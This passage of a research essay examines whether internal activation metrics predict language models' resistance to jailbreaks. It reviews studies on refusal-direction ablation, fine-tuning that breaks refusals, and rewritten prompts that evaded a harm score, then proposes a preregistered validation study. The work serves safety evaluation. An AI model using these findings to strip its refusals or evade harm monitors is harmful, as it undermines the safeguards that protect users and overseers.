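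The comparison needs many models. Suppose the metric has a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the red-team score, the control has one of 0.60, and the metric and control correlate at 0.80 with each other. With 40 independent models, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the first two correlations runs from about −0.05 to 0.25, so the metric might be clearly better than the control or no better. The result would be much easier to interpret if the control's correlation with the red-team score were near zero.

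#### Matched prompts

Another control keeps the contrast between harmful and harmless but removes differences in wording and topic. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show why this is needed. They trained probes to recognize harmful prompts from a model's activations, using harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, much as in AQI. The probes were at least 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, was 84 to 100 percent accurate.

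The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still marked most of the rewritten prompts as harmful, and their accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points. When GPT-4o also changed the structure of these harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes had learned the phrasing typical of harmful-prompt collections. They had also learned to react to alarming words, and wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

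Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes mostly pick up surface patterns. Their results don't show that the models fail to represent harm, because a probe learns whatever most easily separates its training examples, and one trained on matched pairs might learn something better than surface patterns. They also don't show that a metric ranks models wrongly. All the models get the same prompts, so differences in wording might raise every score by about the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

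To test a model-level metric, a researcher could therefore recompute AQI with pairs like the bomb and the bread and check whether the new ranking still agrees with red teaming. If rho fell only from 0.80 to 0.75, wording would not explain the agreement, even if every model's AQI had dropped sharply. If rho fell to 0.20, most of the original agreement probably came from how the models represent topics and phrasing.

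#### Shuffled labels

Researchers can also assign the labels "harmful" and "harmless" to the prompts at random and recompute the metric. This catches a problem that arises when a metric has few prompts and long activation vectors. Suppose activations vary equally and independently in d directions, and we split 2m prompts at random into two groups of m. Along the line between the two group averages, the groups will be about

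√(2d/m)

standard deviations apart. With 11 prompts per group and 100 directions, that is 4.3 standard deviations, enough to separate the groups almost perfectly even though the labels mean nothing. New prompts would show no separation at all. The small difference between 0.298 and 0.287 in the RAS check is reassuring for this reason, because a direction that mostly reflected chance would have lost nearly all its alignment on a new set of prompts.

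A metric computed with shuffled labels should also fail to predict the red-team ranking. With random labels, AQI's Calinski-Harabasz index should be close to 1 for every model, so the order of the models should be arbitrary. To test this, a researcher would shuffle the labels perhaps 1,000 times, repeat every step that uses them (including training AQI's layer weights), and correlate each ranking with the red-team scores. If many of these correlations came close to the one obtained with the real labels, the metric would be responding to something that doesn't depend on the labels, such as the overall spread of a model's activations.

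AQI would probably pass this test easily, because exam questions differ from hateful messages in ways other than harm, and shuffling removes those differences along with any difference in harm. Only matched prompts can separate harm from those other differences.

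## Whether the metric tracks changes to a model and single prompts

All of these controls concern rankings of different models. A metric that ranks models well can still be wrong about two other things a developer may want to know: whether recent training made a model less safe, and whether a particular prompt will get past the model's refusals.

### Models, versions and prompts

Here are invented scores for three models, for three successive versions of model B, and for three harmful prompts given to B's second version. For a single prompt, the red-team score is the share of repeated tries the model resists.

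| What is compared | Internal metric | Red-team score | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A, B and C | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 1 |
| Three versions of B | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | −1 |
| Three prompts to B's second version | 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | −1 |

All three rows can be true at once, because B's scores in the first row are also the scores of its second version and the averages over the three prompts. The metric orders the models perfectly but orders both the versions and the prompts backwards.

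The metric could rank models in the same order as red teaming but fail to track changes to a single model. This could happen if developers who do more safety training raise their models' scores on both measures, while further training of a model on ordinary chat makes its activations more distinct and its refusals weaker. Among prompts, the metric might respond most to violent words, even though the model learned to refuse fraud more reliably than violence.

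People make more errors when they are forced to type faster, but people who type faster usually make fewer, because good typists are both quick and accurate. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* uses this example to explain how an experiment and a correlational study can give opposite results. Ranking 36 models is like the correlational study, and fine-tuning one of them is like the experiment.

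### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure or tumor size, which they often measure because trials that wait for patients to die or recover are slow and expensive. Fleming and DeMets (1996) write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," meaning that correlation with survival is not enough to justify using a measure in its place.

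In their best-known example, patients with ventricular arrhythmia, a type of irregular heartbeat, had almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed the arrhythmia, regulators approved them for severe cases, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. When a trial later compared the drugs with a placebo in people who had had a heart attack, 63 patients died on two of the drugs and 26 in the matching placebo group. The drugs reduced arrhythmia, which did correlate with death, but they increased deaths.

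Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, had proposed a stricter requirement. Call the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T. The surrogate must capture the whole relationship between treatment and outcome, so that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate measurements over time, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the outcome. For a safety metric, the treatment is whatever someone did to the model. Two versions with the same score should be equally easy to attack, whether the change came from safety training, ordinary fine-tuning or deliberate tampering.

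RAS doesn't meet this requirement. The uncensored Llama variant Lexi-V2 has a higher RAS than the original Llama has after five rounds of removing refusal directions (68 against 54), but it complies with 94 percent of harmful requests, against 59 percent. Knowing how each version was made is therefore a better guide to its behavior than RAS alone.

Few measures would meet Prentice's criteria, and failing them does not make a metric useless. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. One difficulty is that a small study can easily miss an effect that the surrogate does not capture, so finding no such effect is weak evidence that there is none.

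Fleming and DeMets give several reasons why a good correlate can fail as a surrogate. It may lie outside the process that causes the outcome, as with a trace of safety training that doesn't help a model resist attacks. A treatment may work through a pathway that the surrogate doesn't measure, or it may change the surrogate without changing other causes of the outcome. They consider unintended effects of the treatment the most important reason. Across 50 trials of ways to lower cholesterol, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total mortality rose by 1 percent.

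A later trial of the cholesterol drug simvastatin found a 30 percent fall in total mortality, so cholesterol predicted the benefit of this treatment but not of the others. Similarly, a metric that detects the removal of refusal directions may miss the effects of fine-tuning on chat data, so researchers would have to validate it for each kind of change.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked a model's weights during harmless fine-tuning and found that safety declined as the weights drifted toward "danger directions", while the safety directions stayed unchanged. If activations behave similarly, a metric based only on a refusal direction could stay the same while the model became easier to misuse.

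Training a model to score well on a metric can also make the metric stop tracking the model's behavior, much as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes for rewards that correlate with the true goal until a system optimizes them.

Fleming and DeMets still recommend surrogates for early trials, where researchers decide which treatments to test in a large, definitive trial. Huang and colleagues recommend much the same use for RAS.

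### Fine-tuning one model in two directions

Lin and colleagues tested N-GLARE on versions of a single base model, all trained on the same dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO gives the model pairs of answers to one prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The researchers marked the safe answer as preferred in forward runs and the harmful answer as preferred in inverse runs. Otherwise, the runs differed only in which parts of the model received small trainable additions to the weights, and how large these additions were.

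During training they tracked two measures of behavior. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that a separate safety model, Qwen3Guard, labels unsafe. The refusal rate is the share that contain phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I refuse to answer". They compared both rates with the separation between jailbreak and ideal-refusal conversations and with the separation between jailbreak and benign ones.

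They report that peaks and troughs in the separations matched fluctuations in behavior, and that the correlations had the same signs in all three layer groups and in both directions of training. The matching peaks are the more useful evidence, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

In this design, all the versions have the same parameter count, pretraining and developer, so differences in size or family can't explain the agreement. Capability may still change during fine-tuning, but probably much less than it differs between a 0.5B model and a 72B one.

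Lin and colleagues also claim that the separation gives early warning, because it often changed before behavior did. In forward runs, the jailbreak-refusal separation changed before the refusal rate in 74 percent of cases, by a median of 4.4 steps. The jailbreak-benign separation changed first in 64 percent of cases, by a median of 1.4 steps. In inverse runs, behavior changed after the separation about 76 percent of the time.

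The shares are hard to interpret without the number of runs. A fair coin flipped 25 times comes up heads at least 16 times (64 percent) about 11 percent of the time. Runs that share a base model and a dataset are also not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A more serious problem is that the jailbreak-refusal separation doesn't consistently change before the unsafe rate. It changed before the unsafe rate in 45 percent of cases and after it in 48 percent. If the separation moves together with the unsafe rate and ahead of the refusal rate, the unsafe rate probably moves ahead of the refusal rate too. A developer who watched for unsafe answers would have received about the same warning. The result supports treating the separation as an early signal of changes in refusal phrases, but not as the "robust early-warning signal" for declining safety that the paper describes.

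Refusal phrases are also where the test is weakest. Preference training on safe answers teaches a model both to refuse more often and to copy the wording of the refusals in the data. N-GLARE may respond to that wording through its fixed refusal template. Suppose a developer trained a model to replace "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" with a friendly change of subject. The keyword count would fall to zero and the separation might change too, but a safety metric should stay the same because the model would give attackers nothing new.

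These runs also tested the separations, not the N-GLARE score, which is built from ratios. If the jailbreak-benign and plain-query-benign separations both doubled, the first ratio wouldn't change. Evidence that the separations follow fine-tuning therefore isn't enough to show that the score does too.

### Checkpoints and cheap attacks

Beyer and colleagues ran a similar test using low-compute attacks instead of internal metrics. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 1 to 300 steps with circuit breakers, a method that aims to disrupt a model's internal representations when it begins to produce harmful content. They then compared each version's results on the low-compute attacks with its results on the full set of six attack methods.

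The relation was generally monotonic for all three proxy attacks. According to the text, direct prompting was clearly better at ranking the versions than the other two attacks, but the figure caption describes the correlations as similar. Correlations were also high for a second training method, but that test used only four checkpoints, and two random orderings of four items match exactly one time in 24.

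If the attack success rates fell steadily during training, the number of training steps would have ranked the versions as well as the proxy did, without any extra measurement. A proxy becomes useful when training stops helping or starts making the model worse, because the developer then can't assume that the last checkpoint is the best.

Beyer and colleagues also compared derivatives of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that various developers had tuned for different purposes. Direct prompting ranked them at least as well as the other two proxies. But its Pearson correlation with the full attack was only 0.62, because several derivatives had ASRs close to zero under direct prompting.

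Circuit breakers would be an awkward test for an internal metric. The method deliberately changes activations, so a metric computed from them would almost certainly change too, whether or not that change was related to the gain in robustness. Ordinary updates can cause a similar problem. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that activation monitors are tied to the geometry of one checkpoint. If fine-tuning rotated the refusal direction slightly, for example, a variant's RAS would fall even if the model refused exactly as before. This may be why the Gemma variant trained on reasoning examples aligned less with the refusal direction than the original, yet complied with fewer harmful requests.

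### Removing a direction

Fine-tuning changes thousands of things in a model at once. Researchers can make a much smaller change by removing one direction from its activations and leaving the weights alone. If h is an activation and v is a direction of length 1, the altered activation is

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

For instance, removing the horizontal direction from (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). If the model then refuses less, the direction plays some part in refusal.

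Lee and colleagues did this in six models, at the layer where harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart. They removed one of four directions while the model answered 100 harmful requests:

- the main direction, along which the model's activations vary most
- the contrastive direction, which the Geometric Fragility Score uses to compare a model with its base model
- the refusal direction, defined as for RAS
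- a random direction, as a control

The table shows the share of requests refused. Bold marks a detectable fall, meaning the 95 percent interval after removal lies entirely below the original interval.

| Model | Unaltered | Main | Contrastive | Refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | **2%** | 17% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86% | 84% | 86% | **68%** | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31% | **8%** | **9%** | **13%** | 28% |
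| SOLAR-10.7B | 22% | 17% | 11% | **6%** | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 93% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

Refusal fell detectably in four of the six models. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance, because two intervals of equal width that just fail to overlap correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. Mistral-7B-v0.3 refused so rarely to begin with that its refusal rate could hardly fall. Gemma's rate could have fallen a lot, but none of the directions made much difference. Gemma may encode refusal in several directions, or its later layers may undo the change.

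Removing a random direction changed refusal by at most three percentage points, so not every disturbance causes the falls. But this control is limited, because removing a random direction changes the activations far less than removing the main one. Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, while the main direction accounts for more of the variance than any other.

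A better control is to remove another high-variance direction. Lee and colleagues did this in Llama with the fourth principal component, and refusal rose from 14 to 32 percent. So removing a high-variance direction doesn't necessarily lower refusal, at least in Llama.

The ablations give causal evidence about refusal, which no ranking of models can do. They give less support to the fragility score, which discounts any overlap between the contrastive and refusal directions. Removing the contrastive direction detectably lowered refusal in only one model, while removing the refusal direction did so in three. The score therefore relies most on the kind of direction the ablations support least. The paper cautions that the experiments don't show that alignment with the refusal direction protects a model against fine-tuning.

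### Forecasting the effect of fine-tuning

The score is meant to predict how a model responds to fine-tuning, and the main evidence that it does is Gemma's result after training on 200 harmless examples. The table shows how often the five initially safe models complied with harmful requests after training on 200 examples and on smaller numbers.

| Model | Fragility score | Before | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 to 150 | 200 |
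|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma differs from the other models only in the last column, where its compliance fell to 68 percent after 200 examples. It complied with every request after 10 examples and still did after 150, so if the researchers had stopped at 150, they would have found no difference between Gemma and the others. The 68 percent is an average of three runs, which ranged from 48 to 80 percent, so the drop is probably real. It is unclear why a model would start refusing some requests again after more harmless training, and the score does not predict that this would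 happen at 200 examples and not at 100.

The column for five examples is arguably more favorable to the score. Tulu has the highest score and was the only model to break down that early. Spearman's rho between score and compliance is about 0.56 in that column, but it depends mostly on Tulu, since the other four models differ by no more than two requests out of 50. Tulu is also the only one of the five whose name identifies it as trained with DPO, which could explain both its score and its early breakdown.

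This experiment tests a forecast, and a metric can forecast well without tracking changes to a model. Lee and colleagues computed the score on the unmodified models, so the results don't show whether it changes when refusal collapses. The collapse would make an excellent test because the model went from refusing nearly everything to complying with nearly everything after ten harmless examples, while its size, family and pretraining stayed the same. A metric of resistance that barely moved between those two versions would clearly have failed, even if it ranked different models well.

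### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

The single prompt is the level furthest from a ranking of models. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) audits a score meant to recognize harmful prompts before the model answers. Researchers usually validate such scores by checking that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. Luo and colleagues asked whether a high score also means an attack will work.

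They inserted three trained vectors at a fixed place near the start of each prompt. They then measured how strongly 20 attention heads, components that draw information from earlier positions, drew on those vectors at the end of the prompt. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts converted the measurements into a score from 0 to 1. Without a fixed place, rewriting a prompt would change both its content and the position of the measurement.

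The main test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, each in a plain and a rewritten form. The researchers froze the score, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer every prompt without the inserted vectors, and used the safety model Llama Guard 3 to label the answers. They report the AUROC, which is 0.5 for a score no better than chance.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Harmful against harmless prompts, plain | 0.936 |
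| Harmful against harmless prompts, rewritten | 0.803 |
| Successful against failed attacks, rewritten harmful prompts | 0.220 |
| The same attacks, using a readout trained on outcomes | 0.930 |

Rewriting the harmful prompts raised the share that produced harmful answers from 5 to 27 percent. Pairing each of the 27 successful attacks with each of the 73 failed ones gives 1,971 pairs, and the successful attack had the higher score in only 22 percent of them. The 95 percent interval for the AUROC runs from 0.109 to 0.343, so the score was significantly worse than chance at identifying successful attacks.

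Part of this reversal comes from differences between rewriting methods, since some methods succeeded more often and also produced lower scores. Subtracting each method's average score raised the AUROC to 0.333, still below chance. A second judge counted only 14 successes, all among the original 27, and the AUROC remained 0.220.

A filter based on the score, with a threshold that blocked about 6 percent of harmless prompts, stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. This was still better than blocking the same share of prompts at random, which would have stopped fewer than half as many successful attacks.

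The worse-than-chance pattern has plausible explanations. A safety-trained model refuses requests it detects as harmful, so the attacks that succeed should mostly be those that produce a weak harm signal. Some of the goals may also be only mildly harmful, which would lower the score and make the model more likely to answer. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that rewriting may weaken the features behind the score and separately change the processes that govern compliance.

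The readout trained on outcomes shows that the same internal measurements contained information about whether an attack would succeed. The researchers trained it to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones and always tested it on goals it had not seen. Its AUROC fell to 0.725 on a different collection of attacks, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. Training the readout also requires judged answers from the model, so a model-level metric built this way would require some red teaming of every model, an expense that internal metrics are supposed to avoid.

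The reversal doesn't refute model-level metrics, because it concerns the order of prompts within one model. The invented table above shows that this order can be wrong while the order of models is right. The result is also in the direction that a metric like RAS assumes, since RAS treats a strong refusal signal on a harmful prompt as evidence that the model will resist. An AUROC of 0.220 for predicting which attacks will succeed is an AUROC of 0.780 for predicting which will fail. The averages are consistent with RAS too, because rewriting lowered the scores of harmful prompts and made the model comply more often.

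Luo and colleagues found similar results with other models, though not in every comparison. They scored the rewritten prompts with three models and compared each set of scores with each model's answers, which gave nine AUROCs. Six were clearly below chance and none was clearly above it. The three for Mistral's answers ranged from 0.386 to 0.491. Mistral had complied with 68 percent of the plain harmful requests, so rewriting had little left to change.

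Mistral's result is a bigger problem than the reversal for metrics based on separation, such as AQI. When the researchers trained and tested the classifier within one pool of prompts, it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.982 in all five models, including Llama and Mistral. But Llama complied with 5 percent of the plain harmful requests, while Mistral complied with 68 percent. However, scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences, so a finer measure of separation might distinguish the two models.

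## A validation study that could tell the explanations apart

Most tests of internal metrics use models that developers have already released, and in those models size, family and safety training vary together. A team that trains its own models can vary these factors separately. The plan below does this with 72 models, using N-GLARE as the example. Reviewers can use the same steps to check a finished study.

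### 1. Name the claim and the decision

The team first writes down what a high score is supposed to mean, which models the claim covers, and how someone will use the score. For N-GLARE, the team could write, "Among chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, those with higher scores resist more automated jailbreaks, and a developer can use the scores to choose which checkpoints to red-team fully."

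Naming the decision helps the team choose an outcome to measure. In this plan every base model has four versions, and a developer might red-team only the two with the highest scores. The obvious outcome is how often those two include the version that resists attacks best. Two versions picked at random would include it half the time.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) include both points in a reporting checklist drawn from 52 papers. They ask evaluators to state which results would lead to which actions, and to register in advance whether the evaluation needs access to internal activations.

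### 2. Fix the metric before the attacks begin

Anyone computing N-GLARE has to choose how many directions define the benign subspace, where to divide the layers into groups, how many slices to cut a conversation into, and how to weight the two ratios. Lin and colleagues also define a separation for only the first 40 percent of the conversation, so the portion to count is another choice. Three options for each of these five settings give 243 versions of the metric.

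If all 243 versions were unrelated to red teaming and to each other, the best of them would still typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with the red-team score across 20 independent models. Real versions resemble each other, so the inflation would be smaller, but readers couldn't tell by how much.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can matter. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse effect.

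The team should therefore choose its settings on models from families outside the study. It should then publish the settings, the exact checkpoints, the prompts, the judge's instructions and the number of versions it tried. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template that covers nearly all of this.

One objection is that researchers can explore first and register only the version that worked. Vaccaro replies that a public record makes lying riskier, which is true but not very reassuring when a metric takes minutes to compute. It would be safer for one group to publish the scores of all 72 models before another group runs any attacks. A partial precedent is a program at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models on data their developers can't see. It started with image analysis, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model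 Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026).

There is little official guidance for a study like this. NIST's January 2026 call for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, calls preregistration best practice but excludes red teaming from its scope. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues did not require preregistration as of late 2025. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half of the papers discussed validity.

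### 3. Choose the models

The team takes 18 pretrained models, three from each of six families, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It fine-tunes four versions of each model on 20,000 examples, of which 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 show a refusal of a harmful request. The rest are ordinary chat, so all versions get the same amount of training. The refusals should vary in wording and avoid N-GLARE's refusal template.

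This crossed design allows three clean comparisons. The figures below show how much less compute the team would need if it used only one size, one level of safety training or one family. They assume the attack that Beyer and colleagues used, which takes 144 processor-hours per model.

| To isolate | Compare models with the same | Pairs | Extra models | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | family and safety training | 72 | 48 | 6,924 |
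| Safety training | family and size | 108 | 54 | 7,790 |
| Family | size and safety training | 180 | 60 | 8,655 |

Attacking all 72 models takes about 10,400 hours. The models form 2,556 pairs, and 2,196 of these differ in at least two respects, so a single correlation across the whole pool would mostly reflect pairs that can't separate the explanations.

The safety training comparison is the strongest because the team decides which examples each version gets. For model size and family, the team has to use what developers provide, and developers may have trained their small models on different data from their large ones.

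Like stripped models, versions with no safety examples will probably be easy to recognize, so the team should report every result with and without them. Excluding them leaves 54 models and 54 safety-training pairs.

The team also sets aside eight released models from two other families and tests them only at the end. Developers' own safety training is more varied than anything in the 72 models, so a metric that works on the team's versions could fail on the developers' models.

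### 4. Choose two red teams and the control tests

The first red team uses the same six attack methods and 300 requests as Beyer and colleagues. The second uses 100 new requests, different attack methods and a different judge. People check a sample of each judge's decisions for every model.

Both red teams must still test the same property. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a ranking from newly generated red-team prompts with one from a combination of existing refusal and content moderation tests, and Spearman's rho was −0.044. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family resisted 98 to 99 percent of the red-team prompts but scored about 42 percent on one moderation test, because they refused so often that the moderation classifier had little to flag. A metric could not have agreed well with both rankings. If the two red teams in this plan test the same property, the correlation between them also estimates their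 reliability.

The study should also compute the metric on a second set of prompts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trained activation probes on four datasets about compliance with rules and tested them on seven safety datasets, where their average AUROC was 0.552, close to guessing. Those probes classified single texts, but a model-level score could similarly depend on the prompts used to compute it.

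Three more tests complete the set:

- an over-refusal test
- a capability score that combines several benchmarks
- a negative control, which is N-GLARE computed on conversations that drift toward cooking instead of harm, with a fixed remark about the weather in place of the refusal

These tests take much less processor time than the attacks. Desai and colleagues needed about 20 processor-hours per model for all their benchmarks. If the second red team needs as much processor time per request as the first, the attacks on all 80 models will take about 15,400 processor-hours, or ten days on 64 processors.

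### 5. State what the rival explanations predict

Before the attacks begin, the team writes down the results it would expect if something other than resistance to attacks explained the agreement:

- If the metric tracks size, it will order different sizes correctly but order versions of the same base model at random.
- If it tracks family, it will agree with red teaming only in comparisons between families.
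- If it responds to a harmless trace of safety training, it will order the versions correctly but won't predict which base models gained the most resistance from the same training.
- If the agreement comes from shared prompts or a shared judge, it will weaken with the second red team.
- If the metric measures general caution, it will predict over-refusal as well as it predicts resistance.
- If it responds to any kind of fine-tuning, the cooking version will work about as well.

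The team also names the simpler predictors that the metric has to beat: the number of parameters, the capability score and direct prompting.

### 6. Set the analysis

Let q be the share of requests that a model resists, M its metric score, N its number of parameters and C its capability score. The main regression is

logit(q) = a(family) + bM + c ln N + dC.

The constant a(family) differs by family and absorbs whatever the models in a family have in common. The coefficient b therefore depends only on comparisons within families, and it should be positive if the metric works.

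A separate constant for each of the 18 base models makes the test stricter. All four versions of a base model have the same size, so size drops out and b depends only on how the versions differ. The team can also add a constant for each number of safety examples, which removes the average effect of the training. A positive b would then mean that resistance rose more than usual where the metric did. This is the best way in the plan to detect a metric that responds only to a trace of training.

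The team should fit each equation with and without C, in case controlling for capability removes part of the real effect. Direct prompting doesn't belong in these equations, because it measures nearly the same property as the red-team score.

A second NIST document, AI 800-3, recommends generalized linear mixed models for evaluation data and demonstrates them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Here, a mixed model would treat each request as a separate observation and allow some requests to be harder to resist than others.

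#### Predicting a family the analysis has not seen

The regression shows whether the metric works within the six families, but a developer with a new model family needs to know whether it works there too. *ModelLens* (2026) points out that holding out random models can't show this, because relatives of the test models remain in the training data. Predictions can be much worse for unseen families. When Sakib and colleagues predicted where in an agent's tools a model was most vulnerable to planted text, their predictions for unseen families were worse than a simple baseline.

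The team therefore removes one family, fits two equations to the other 60 models, and predicts the 12 it removed:

- without the metric: logit(q) = a + c ln N + dC + eD
- with the metric: logit(q) = a + bM + c ln N + dC + eD

D is the share of plain harmful requests that the model refuses. The equations have no family constant, because nobody would know its value for a new family. The team repeats this for all six families and compares the equations by their average error in predicting the attack success rate and by the share of the 66 pairs in each family that they order correctly.

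Every choice that depends on data has to use only the other five families. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, did this by withholding one family at a time and using only the remaining families to choose the predictors, their scaling and even the sign of some scores. It still describes the result as a sensitivity analysis because the researchers had already looked at all three families. This plan avoids that problem by leaving two families untouched.

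Some predictors pass this kind of test. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicted full benchmark scores from a tenth of the questions, and its best method had a typical error of about 1.9 points on held-out families.

### 7. Add families before adding models

Seventy-two models sound like plenty, but the claim about new families rests on a sample of six. Suppose the true value of b varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the estimate from one family of m models has a sampling variance of 1/m. With F families, the variance of the average estimate is

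(0.3² + 1/m) / F.

More models per family shrink only the 1/m, while more families shrink everything. These are the resulting 95 percent margins of error:

| Families | Models per family | Total models | Margin of error for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 72 | ±0.44 |
| 6 | 24 | 144 | ±0.38 |
| 6 | unlimited | unlimited | ±0.31 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | ±0.32 |

Spreading the 72 models across twelve families instead of six helps more than doubling the number of models, and almost as much as having unlimited models from six families.

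Six families is also close to the minimum for a significance test. If the metric had no relation to resistance, b would be equally likely to be positive or negative in each family, and all six signs would match 3.1 percent of the time. With five families, the figure is 6.3 percent, so even full agreement would miss the usual 5 percent threshold. *Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) reports the same minimum for a related method in economics, which needs five clusters to detect effects at the 10 percent level and six at the 5 percent level.

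A team with a fixed budget should consider sending fewer requests to each model and testing more families. Cutting the first red team from 300 requests per model to 100 raises the standard error of a 50 percent attack success rate from 2.9 to 5 points. It also frees enough requests to attack twelve more families of 12 models each at 100 requests per model. Few developers publish pretrained models in three suitable sizes, so some of the added families might contribute only one or two sizes.

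### 8. Decide what each result would permit

The team now sets its failure conditions. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment, but these would be reasonable:

- The claim about checkpoints fails if the two highest-scoring versions include the most resistant one for fewer than 15 of the 18 base models. Random choice would give about nine.
- Any claim that the metric works within families in general fails if b is negative in even one of the six.
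- The claim that the metric adds information fails unless it reduces the prediction error for all six held-out families. A useless metric would reduce it for five or more about 11 percent of the time, if the six tests were independent.

The team should also settle the wording of its conclusions in advance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, registered its plan publicly and tied each possible falsifying result to particular statements in its abstract. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the decision criteria and reporting the claim that the evidence supports instead of the raw observation. The team could register the following table.

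| Result | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The metric orders versions correctly in one family but not in the others | Screens checkpoints within one family |
| It orders versions correctly in all six families but can't predict a held-out family | Screens checkpoints within each of these families, with scores that aren't comparable between them |
| It predicts held-out families but adds nothing to size, capability and direct prompting | Predicts red-team results for new families, with no advantage over simpler predictors |
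| It adds to those predictors, but only for the first red team | Predicts that red team's results for new families |
| It adds to them for both red teams but predicts over-refusal equally well | Measures general caution across families |
| It adds to them for both red teams, predicts over-refusal only weakly, beats the cooking version clearly, and predicts resistance among versions with equal safety training | Measures refusal robustness across families |

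Each claim covers only the model sizes and kinds of attack in the study. The table leaves out a high correlation across all 72 models because that result alone supports none of these claims. If the metric fails on the two untouched families, the team should drop the words "across families" and "new families", whatever the other results.

### A version for ten models

A team that can test only ten models should not draw them from ten families and report a correlation. With so few models, the coefficient would be very imprecise, and differences in size or family could explain the whole correlation.

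Five pairs would be more informative. The team takes one base model from each of five families and makes two versions of it, one trained on 100 safety examples and the other on 10,000. Size and family are the same within each pair, so neither can explain why the metric scores one version higher. A useless metric would order all five pairs correctly 3 percent of the time. It would get at least four right 19 percent of the time, so the team should count anything less than five as a failure.

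With 50 requests per model, the attacks take about 240 processor-hours. The difference between two attack success rates then has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so a gap of less than 20 points could easily be noise. The team can register a rule for handling small gaps, such as running 50 more requests on any pair with a gap below 20 points. Vaccaro's template allows such staged plans if the team registers the rule before collecting the data.

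The cooking control takes almost no extra work because it needs no attacks or judge. If it also orders all five pairs correctly, the metric may be responding to fine-tuning in general. The team can also check for capability and over-refusal without new attacks by computing the metric on some of the open models in the data that Desai and colleagues released.

A team that can't train models could use pairs that developers have released, such as a model before and after a safety update. These updates usually change other things too, so a correct ordering would be weaker evidence. Even if a team trained its own versions, five correct pairs would support only the claim that the metric detected a large difference in this kind of safety training in five families.
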